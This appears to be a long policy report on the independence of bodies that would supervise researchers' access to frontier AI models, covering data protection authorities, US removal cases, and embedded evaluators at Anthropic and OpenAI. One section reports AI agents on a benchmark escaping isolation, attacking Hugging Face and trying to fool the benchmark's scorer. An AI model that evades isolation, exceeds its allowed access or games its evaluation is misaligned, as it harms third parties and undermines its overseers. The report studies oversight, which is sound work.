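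Part of the difficulty comes from how the GDPR divides work among national authorities. The authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases and is the company's only point of contact. Many large American technology companies have chosen Ireland, so the Irish authority handles a large share of the most difficult cases, and it must also deal with complaints from the public free of charge. If the EU assigned the supervision of AI models under the same rule, developers could again choose their supervisor by choosing where to put their main EU establishment. A single EU supervisor would avoid this. Without one, the other countries' supervisors would need a way to overrule the lead supervisor, as they did over Meta's fine.

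Legal protection for the supervisors themselves has been slow too.

| Country | Commission's first formal letter | Ruling | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | July 2005 | March 2010 | 4 years 8 months |
| Austria | July 2005 | October 2012 | 7 years 3 months |
| Hungary | January 2012 | April 2014 | 2 years 3 months |

Even the fastest ruling came when Jóri had less than six months of the original term left. Hungary had argued that it couldn't restore Jóri without dismissing the new head, which would also violate the authority's independence. The court replied that how Hungary should comply was a separate question. A government can therefore lose such a case and still keep its new appointee in office.

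If a court took two years to rule on a supervisor's dismissal, the ruling would come several generations of AI models too late. Letting dismissed supervisors stay in office until a court has ruled would help. This would sometimes keep an unsuitable person in the job for a few months, but that seems the smaller risk, particularly if a panel makes the important decisions.

### Removals in the United States

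American law has moved away from the European standard. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which dates from 2004, checks whether the government follows the safeguards on its surveillance programmes. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one Republican. Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board* reports that the board could not take on new projects without a quorum.

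Two of the three removed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Trump had nominated both in 2018, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, so the power to choose members was evidently not enough for him. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the removals were unlawful. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* quotes his reasoning that an unlimited power of removal would leave the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee". Walton's concern is close to what the European court meant by prior compliance.

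The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2025), soon suspended Walton's ruling during the appeal. The appeal concerns whether Congress had restricted the president's power to remove members. In October 2025 the appeals court put the case on hold to wait for the Supreme Court, as Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reports.

The related case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Congress had given each commissioner a seven-year term and allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners because their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled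 6–3 that the restriction on removal was unconstitutional. It also overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same restriction.

The majority's argument closely resembles Germany's losing argument in 2010. It held that officials who enforce the law use the president's power, so the president must be able to remove them, and voters can then hold the president responsible. The majority also doubted that independent agencies are independent, since they often end up following Congress. That is a fair warning about designs that replace one form of political control with another, but it doesn't help a supervisor whose decisions affect companies that the president wants to promote or punish.

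The ruling dealt only with the FTC. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, dozens of other agencies have similar removal protections that now appear legally precarious. The governors of the Federal Reserve kept theirs in a separate decision on the same day. The Supreme Court also noted that some offices may not exercise executive power at all, and did not decide their status.

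The privacy board might qualify for that exception, because it mainly reviews and reports. In November 2026, James was still urging the courts to protect the board's independence in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026). If the board wins, Congress could probably create an AI supervisor that investigates and publishes, with members whom the president can't dismiss at will. The members would probably lose that protection if the supervisor could also fine companies or order them to admit researchers. A federal supervisor may therefore be unable to have both those powers and independence. A state could set up its own body, since the ruling concerns the president's authority over federal officials, but Congress could override the state's law.

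### Social Security records without a supervisor

A dispute over American Social Security records shows what happens when nobody independent controls access. In early 2025 the Social Security Administration gave the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting group, access to records on most of the population. Two unions and a retirees' group sued. In March a federal judge in Maryland temporarily blocked the access, finding that the government had not justified its need for such broad access. In June the Supreme Court let DOGE use the records while the case continued.

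In January 2026, the government had to correct its account. It told the Maryland court in a filing that DOGE staff had shared agency data through an outside server that the agency had not approved for this purpose. The agency couldn't determine exactly what they had shared.

European data protection law would have let an authority enter, inspect the systems and order a halt without waiting for a lawsuit, though the authority might not have acted in time. In the United States, judges had to rely largely on what the agency told them. Bloch-Wehba (2026) argues in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3* that the Privacy Act of 1974, the main federal law on government records, urgently needs independent oversight and wider coverage.

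The main lesson for AI is that a supervisor needs technical staff who can inspect a company's servers, and a legal right to send them in. A court can settle a dispute between a company and a researcher, but it can't easily discover that the company's account of its own servers is wrong.

### Public bodies that could supervise access to AI models

No existing body does well on all six questions. The table describes the main public candidates, with private auditors for comparison.

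| Candidate | Who appoints and dismisses | Who pays | What it can inspect | Whom it can penalise | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | European Commission | EU budget, through the Commission | Documents and models, including weights | AI developers, through the Commission | Companies, to the EU courts |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | Science department | What companies agree to show | Nobody | No binding orders to appeal against |
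| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department | Federal budget | What companies agree to show | Nobody | No binding orders to appeal against |
| Data protection authority | State, with strict limits on dismissal | State, through a separate budget | Personal data and related information | Companies, sometimes public bodies | Anyone its decisions bind, and neglected complainants |
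| Private auditors | Their own owners or boards | Often the company under audit | What the contract allows | Nobody, but they can withhold approval | Depends on the contract |

The European AI Office has the strongest powers over models, but its structure resembles the one Austria defended unsuccessfully in court. Its staff work for the Commission, which controls their careers. The Commission also wants European businesses to adopt AI, and it negotiates trade with the country where most frontier developers are based. This is legal because the requirement of complete independence applies to supervisors of personal data, and the AI Act doesn't extend it to the AI Office. But a researcher whose findings embarrassed a major developer during trade talks would have some reason to worry about the Office's independence.

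The EU has dealt with a similar problem in its own institutions through the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how they, including the Commission, handle personal data. Under the rules that the Court of Justice of the European Union cited in the Hungarian case, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU jointly choose the supervisor from a list that the Commission draws up after a public call for candidates. The term is five years, and only the Court of Justice can dismiss the supervisor early. An AI supervisor under the same rules could take over decisions about researchers' access and leave the AI Office to enforce the rest of the AI Act. The two bodies would have to share technical staff or compete for them, which is a real drawback when so few people have the skills.

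The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have more experience of testing frontier models than most public bodies. The UK government set up its institute inside the science department without statutory powers, and the American centre belongs to the Commerce Department's standards agency. Both work with developers by agreement and need their goodwill to see new models, so they are badly placed to overrule a developer's objections. They would still make good technical advisers to a supervisor.

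Data protection authorities have the strongest protection against pressure. They can also enter premises and examine equipment, but only for purposes connected with personal data. Whether that lets them examine model weights depends on a separate legal question. They also lack staff who can judge whether reading five layers of activations would help a thief. A legislature could give them the new task and a budget to hire for it, but it would have to make sure the AI work didn't take staff away from existing complaints.

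### Private auditors and their ties

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues propose giving most of the auditing work to private auditors, both commercial and non-profit. They argue that this avoids both self-assessment by companies and complete reliance on governments for expertise and speed. Brundage works at AVERI, and some of the other contributors work at METR and Apollo Research. All three organizations would have a role in such a system.

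Under the proposal, auditors would disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that leave them less dependent on the companies they audit. Auditors would have access to internals, governance records and staff. A finding would lapse once the assumptions behind it no longer held.

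They rank audits in four levels by how much an auditor has to rely on the company's word. The first matches the best current practice, and the second is a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. For some time, then, even a good auditor will have to trust the company about some things, and a supervisor with legal powers of inspection could check some of them.

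A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the system. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The government would approve the new body's standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Losing accreditation would be a fairly serious penalty, but it would fall on the auditor rather than the developer.

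The accounting board also shows how hard it is to protect such a body in the United States. Originally, only the Securities and Exchange Commission could remove the board's members, and only for specified causes, while the commissioners had their own protection from removal. The Supreme Court struck down this double protection in 2010, so the commission can now remove members at will. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably remove the commissioners too. An AI version with the same legal design would have little protection against a president who disliked its auditors.

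*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider evaluators too close to the leading companies to be independent. They also object to evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long been concerned about AI risk. METR took part in the outside investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

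METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended. Others in the field told Curi that AI research has always been a small world and that people from the companies are well suited to evaluating models. Nothing in the report suggests that the investigators got anything wrong. But the European court held that a supervisor should be above suspicion of partiality, and METR's answer about funding and dates doesn't meet so strict a standard, though perhaps no expert in frontier AI could. The critics aren't neutral either, since the White House prefers to let the industry police itself, which would be unlikely to put more distance between companies and their evaluators.

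Some alternatives are worse by the same test. Elon Musk, whose company develops frontier models, suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Competitors would have a strong motive to find faults, but an equally strong motive to learn how the other company's model works. A contractor with no connection to AI safety would avoid the complaint about effective altruism but might depend on the government or the developers for other business.

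### Separating the supervisor from the research

Ties are easier to manage if the supervisor doesn't do the research. Mozilla's 2024 report, by Esme Harrington and Mathias Vermeulen of the consultancy AWO, makes eight recommendations. Seven are improvements to what companies already do, such as subsidising access and letting researchers appeal account suspensions. The eighth, for governments, is the independently run access programme. Harrington and Vermeulen also argue that no single outside organisation, not even a public AI safety institute, should do all the external research, because it would become a bottleneck and leave out expertise it lacked.

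Under such a programme, the supervisor would decide who gets access, to what and on which conditions, while many separate teams did the studies. It would need enough technical staff to check a company's claims and question outside advisers, but not the world's best interpretability researchers. Its decision-makers could come from statistics, computer security or medical regulation, where people understand confidential data and have fewer personal ties to AI companies. An adviser with a conflict of interest could still explain what a particular activation reveals, as long as somebody else made the decision.

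Researchers could also have ties to companies without discrediting the whole system. If one team's findings looked suspiciously favorable to a developer, the supervisor could admit a second team to test the same checkpoint. A single official evaluator could not check its own work this way, however carefully it chose its staff.

A parliament can still weaken a supervisor by underfunding it, without dismissing anybody. One remedy is to require developers to pay a fee into a common fund at a rate set in law. The Digital Services Act already charges very large platforms an annual fee for their supervision. A developer couldn't lower its fee by complaining about a particular decision, and the supervisor wouldn't have to ask for more money just after refusing a company that a minister favours. The fee would have to cover computing time as well as salaries, or the supervisor could approve projects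 that no university could afford to run.

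## Access by private agreement at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Evaluators who want internal access to a frontier AI company have no outside supervisor to apply to, so they negotiate with the company. In the second half of 2026, a few negotiated unusually close access, first at OpenAI, after its AI agents had broken into another company, and then at Anthropic.

### The Hugging Face investigation

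In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a system they used to install software. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

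OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. The agreement covered seven questions about what the agents had done and why. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI's response to the attack. The investigators could therefore explain the agents' behaviour but not judge whether the company had handled the matter well.

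The three researchers were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back for two more days in early August, so they could ask how it had assembled the data, and for another two in mid-August, after they had pointed out gaps in the transcripts. By the end of the six days, they had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents and about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought. This was too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

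METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 in free API credits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but it agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They report that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

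The public learned more from METR and Redwood's report than from OpenAI's. The Standard's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* called it the fullest account so far. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and left the main questions unanswered.

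But a footnote in the investigators' report shows the weakness of access by invitation. METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They write that this influenced some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The European court described much the same problem, which it called prior compliance, when German authorities had to worry about being overruled. Most evaluators probably face this problem, though few would admit it so openly.

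### The September pledges

The breach strengthened the case for letting outsiders see how a company works as well as what its finished models do. Apollo Research, which wants to do this work itself, argued for such access on 29 September in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The paper points out that nobody could have caught the Hugging Face incident by testing a final checkpoint, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses only internally. Others depend on whether the company's monitors cover every use of a model and on how staff respond to a warning, neither of which an evaluator can learn by questioning the model.

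By then both companies had promised something close to what Apollo wanted. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside an AI company. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as completed models, according to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 12 September with his own promise of employee-like access.

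Both companies also made promises about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Amodei wanted evaluators to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

A third commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, requires less. Its signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A company could do that without giving anyone the access of an employee. This difference became important in November, when OpenAI presented its new programme as fulfilling the Accord.

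Nobody had settled what embedded evaluators should be able to see. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work, but as a private standard it can't oblige companies to offer them. It is more useful for disclosure. Transluce, a non-profit research lab now working with OpenAI, plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions it operated under, which should at least make its terms easier to compare with other evaluators'.

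Soon after the pledges, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They write that company policy on such investigations was still developing while Korbak worked on one, and that conduct that had been normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for dismissal. Accounts of the firings differ, and the letter gives only their side.

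Whatever the reasons, the firings could easily make other employees reluctant to help an evaluator. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to end its work with METR or to restrict auditors much more tightly, and they urged it to keep Altman's promise. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes more broadly that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) uses the episode to argue against self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so is not neutral.

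### Anthropic's evaluators

On 18 September, Anthropic announced the consultancy Accenture as its first partner after the pledge. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. It concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

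On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can see about as much through the internal tools as the company's own risk assessors can. Risk assessors are a sensible comparison because employees in other jobs may have access that has nothing to do with judging risk.

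METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to redact sensitive information in predefined categories, but it also decides what falls within them, even if METR disagrees. A category such as "training information" could cover a great deal.

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. Evaluators are meant to examine this evidence and tell the public what they conclude. The public can rely on those conclusions only as far as the evaluators are independent, so Anthropic writes that they shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture fits that description less well than METR. It may well have no equity in Anthropic, but it plans to spend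 $1 billion on their partnership, which gives it a strong reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Gyges also doubts that METR is independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. The stronger objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei's comparison with supervisors who work inside banks therefore doesn't hold, because a bank that threw out its examiners would have to answer to the government that sent them.

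According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that access is of little use to reviewers who lack the right expertise, and that results are hard to compare if every reviewer uses a different method. Repeating another team's test may also require the model's weights. None of the announced terms would give a second team the same access METR had so that it could check METR's work.

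### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR publicly criticised Anthropic before working inside the company. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the framing and coarseness of its questions, and because people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

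On 5 November METR published two reports that drew on much deeper access. One, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examines Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had shared a private version of the risk report and extensive other data with METR.

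*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements about how much AI had sped up its research. Anthropic was less confident in private. Its public statement said the speedup was significant but less than a factor of two. In private, its central estimate was just below two. It thought that figure more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

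An outsider with only the public report could not have noticed this. Anthropic also seems to have let METR publish the comparison even though it was mildly embarrassing. That counts in the company's favour, because in this case at least it did not use redaction to protect its reputation.

The second report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was harder to publish. The evaluators tried to determine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Most of the METR staff involved put the acceleration at about twofold for well-specified tasks, according to Brinsa. METR could freely share its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

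METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they removed. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were quite uncertain how to fit it together. Readers would lose little by taking METR's word for evidence that pointed clearly one way, but when experts could reasonably disagree, outsiders need to see the evidence to form their own view.

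Anthropic described the redactions as removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is stronger here than in most studies, because the subject was how to do AI research faster and the most informative evidence was probably also what a competitor would most want. Publishing that evidence might even be dangerous. But Anthropic alone decided that each redaction was necessary. A public supervisor could have read the full report and confirmed that every redaction served the stated purpose, without revealing the redacted text.

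The scope of Anthropic's right to redact is also somewhat unclear. According to EconoTimes, the October terms limit redactions to predefined categories, but METR writes in both November reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The two descriptions may refer to different agreements.

### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations. The table draws on the organisations' announcements and on the extracts from OpenAI's page in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

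| Evaluator | Question | Length and staff | Main access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would anyone detect it? | Six people for four months | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, some staff |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during a training run? | Not announced | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform |
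| METR | What misbehaviour did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss in its largest reinforcement learning run? | Not announced | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating? | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, raw chain of thought, selected tests, old transcripts, safety documents |

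Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Within the agreed training run, METR sets its own priorities and can change its experiments as it goes, the kind of freedom interpretability researchers would want. OpenAI and METR have also reached a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would cover the monitors OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving models.

Apollo Research will examine, in four steps, whether training rewarded subversion, whether hard tests bring it out, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Evaluators with only the finished model could attempt the hard tests and perhaps assess whether the reasoning is detectable, but they would need OpenAI's records to examine training and internal use.

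Only Goodfire's project is plainly about activations and other signals inside the model. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and its assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may be valuable, but the evaluator with the clearest view of the model's internals reports mainly to the company that built it.

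Most of the other access is to records and to the models' behaviour. Questioning a model is only black-box access, even if the checkpoint is unreleased. But outsiders have not usually had so many training records, and these may be more useful than activations for the questions Apollo and METR are asking.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually frank account of the pilot's terms. Transluce's staff will work on OpenAI's premises and devices. OpenAI approves each person and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. OpenAI pays for the computing, and Transluce accepts no payment. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how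 that affected its conclusions.

Six weeks is about 30 working days, or fewer given the holidays in the middle. That is more than the minimum of 20 that Charnock and colleagues propose, and much more than the six days METR and Redwood had in the summer. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow up in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and broader access, but they haven't settled the details.

### Staff, disputes and conflicts of interest

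Talking to employees is one of the main advantages of working inside a company, and OpenAI has restricted it. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's evaluators can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before talking substantively. This rule prevents an engineer who is worried about a model from telling an evaluator in confidence.

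Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The attestation rule is defensible, since an employee may be wrong or guessing about another team's work, and readers would take a quotation as fact. But a company can also use the rule to keep out an accurate statement that nobody can prove from documents. If Apollo had been able to publish such statements alongside the company's denial, readers could have judged for themselves.

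Disputes about access or redactions go first to the evaluator's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also go directly to the committee, which is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit behind the company. The committee will receive Transluce's unredacted report, and it comes closer than anyone else in either programme to being an outside reader of the redacted evidence. Transluce calls the committee independent. It may be independent of the executives, but it would fail the test for a supervisor because it is part of the organisation under study.

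OpenAI also has rules on disclosing conflicts, cooling-off periods, and how long evaluators must wait before publishing certain findings. According to Reuters, the companies mainly fear that an evaluator will carry secrets to a rival. In October the two sides were discussing whether company staff should watch evaluators at work, and whether to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If that bar applied to whole organisations, METR could not work with both Anthropic and OpenAI, as it now does. If it applied only to individuals, METR would need two separate teams, and neither could make the comparisons between the companies that the public would presumably want.

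Having company staff watch the evaluators would also tip the company off about what they suspect, just as reading their access logs would.

### Redaction and the right to describe it

The evaluators have generally accepted redaction in exchange for the right to tell readers about it, though the exact terms vary. Apollo Research calls such disclosure "meta-transparency", and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes it as an essential part of the agreement.

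| Agreement | What the company can have removed | What the evaluator can still tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and METR, Hugging Face investigation | Any non-public information, and all but 30 passages of raw reasoning | The scope and terms, and most redactions in agreed wording |
| Anthropic and METR, November reports | Any non-public information | That redactions exist, and whether findings depend on them |
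| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions and refused attestations affect the conclusions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and every result about internal-only models | Which access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

Apollo's terms are the best on paper because they don't let a company block a finding for being unfavourable, which is the motive that people worry about most. They would be hard to enforce, since a company with that motive would be unlikely to admit it. The most restrictive term is the ban in Transluce's agreement on publishing results about internal-only models. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was internal-only. Under Transluce's terms, an evaluator who had spotted the danger a month earlier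 could have told OpenAI and the committee but not the public or Hugging Face.

Even so, the right to describe what is missing probably discourages some unnecessary redactions, because each one slightly harms the company's reputation. A company that redacts heavily has to accept a published statement saying so, and Brinsa took his title from METR's statement that most of its best evidence was missing. Such a statement doesn't help anyone check the finding, however.

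### Objections and replies

Most critics of OpenAI's pilot welcome it but object that it falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An evaluator that sees only what it thought to request won't find a problem nobody told it about.

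Mowshowitz also approves of the four evaluators OpenAI chose, and points out that the company invited them voluntarily. But he notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, which looks to him like a retreat. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI kept working with METR, so the fired researchers' worst fear did not come true, but they were right to expect narrower access than Altman had promised.

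OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and OpenAI has a process for turning what evaluators hear informally into statements they can use. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said the evaluators have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Her statement is consistent with access that is much narrower than an employee's.

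The companies have a reasonable case for starting small. Embedding outsiders is new, a leak could be very damaging, and a trial of six weeks or four months lets both sides find out what goes wrong. But the company also decides whether to expand the trial. Two people familiar with the October negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, only weeks after endorsing editorial independence. Another person with knowledge of past dealings said that what a company considers its crucial intellectual property often overlaps with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, so disputes over redaction are likely to recur even if both sides behave well.

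Anthropic seems to accept that the arrangement needs outside support. It aims to produce a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence.

### What is open to academics

The companies chose all of these evaluators, which include non-profits, a consultancy and an interpretability firm, but no university. Neither company has announced a way for academics to apply for similar access. A university researcher who wants to see a frontier model's activations could take a job with one of the chosen organisations or persuade one to study their question, but either way the research would have to fit the scope that the organisation had negotiated.

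Otherwise academics have much the same options as before. They can use an ordinary account, study open models, and read what the evaluators publish. METR's reports are useful evidence about AI companies, but academics can't reanalyse data that Anthropic or OpenAI has redacted. Transluce acknowledges that embedded assessments can't replace other kinds of public oversight, and says it will keep supporting efforts to expand access for other researchers.

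### Scores

In the table, 0 means a part is missing, 1 means it exists but depends largely on the company, and 2 means it is about as good as in the systems that govern access to sensitive data. The Anthropic column covers only the company's terms with METR, because Anthropic has published less about its terms with the others.

| Part | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | 1: Anthropic picks the evaluator | 1: OpenAI picks the evaluators and approves Transluce's staff individually |
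| Power to compel access | 0: Anthropic can withdraw its invitation | 0: OpenAI decides on each request |
| Secure environment | 2: company offices and equipment, with tools like those of internal risk teams | 1: company offices and devices, but selected material and no Slack |
| Output check | 1: no veto, but Anthropic decides what to redact | 1: redactions on request, with appeal to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
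| Access log | 0: no outside reader announced | 1: no outside reader announced, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals |
| Supervisor | 0: none | 0: none, since the committee belongs to OpenAI's own foundation |

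## Whether model weights are personal data, and what changes if they are not

European regulators have disagreed since 2024 about whether model weights are personal data, but the answer matters less for outside researchers than the dispute suggests. An obvious objection to governing a frontier model like a health database is that a model, unlike the database, isn't about people. If weights aren't personal data, the GDPR gives its independent authorities no power over them, and a company could argue that the rest of the template was built for a different problem.

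### Two regulators, two answers

Under the GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to an identified or identifiable living person. A person is identifiable if the holder or anyone else could work out who that person is by means reasonably likely to be used. Applying this test to model weights means asking whether anything in them relates to a particular person and whether anyone could realistically extract it.

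In July 2024, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information concluded that model weights are not personal data. Its paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) uses the example of a sentence accusing someone called Mia Müller of lying. Before the model processes the name, software splits it into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts the weights so that "ller" becomes a likely continuation of "Mü" in some contexts and an unlikely one in others. According to the authority, this captures a pattern in the German language and reveals nothing about Mia Müller.

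The authority contrasts such fragments with data the Court of Justice has treated as personal, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, each of which points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. It also rejects a comparison with encryption, because no key can restore a model's training data the way a decryption key completely restores an encrypted text.

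Researchers had by then extracted personal details from models. The authority replied that details that look real may match the training data by coincidence, and that an attacker can rule this out only with the training data, which companies rarely publish. It also doubted that anyone was reasonably likely to use these attacks, because they take a lot of skill and money and might be illegal in Germany. On this view, nobody can demand that a company delete their details from the weights, although they can make demands about a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

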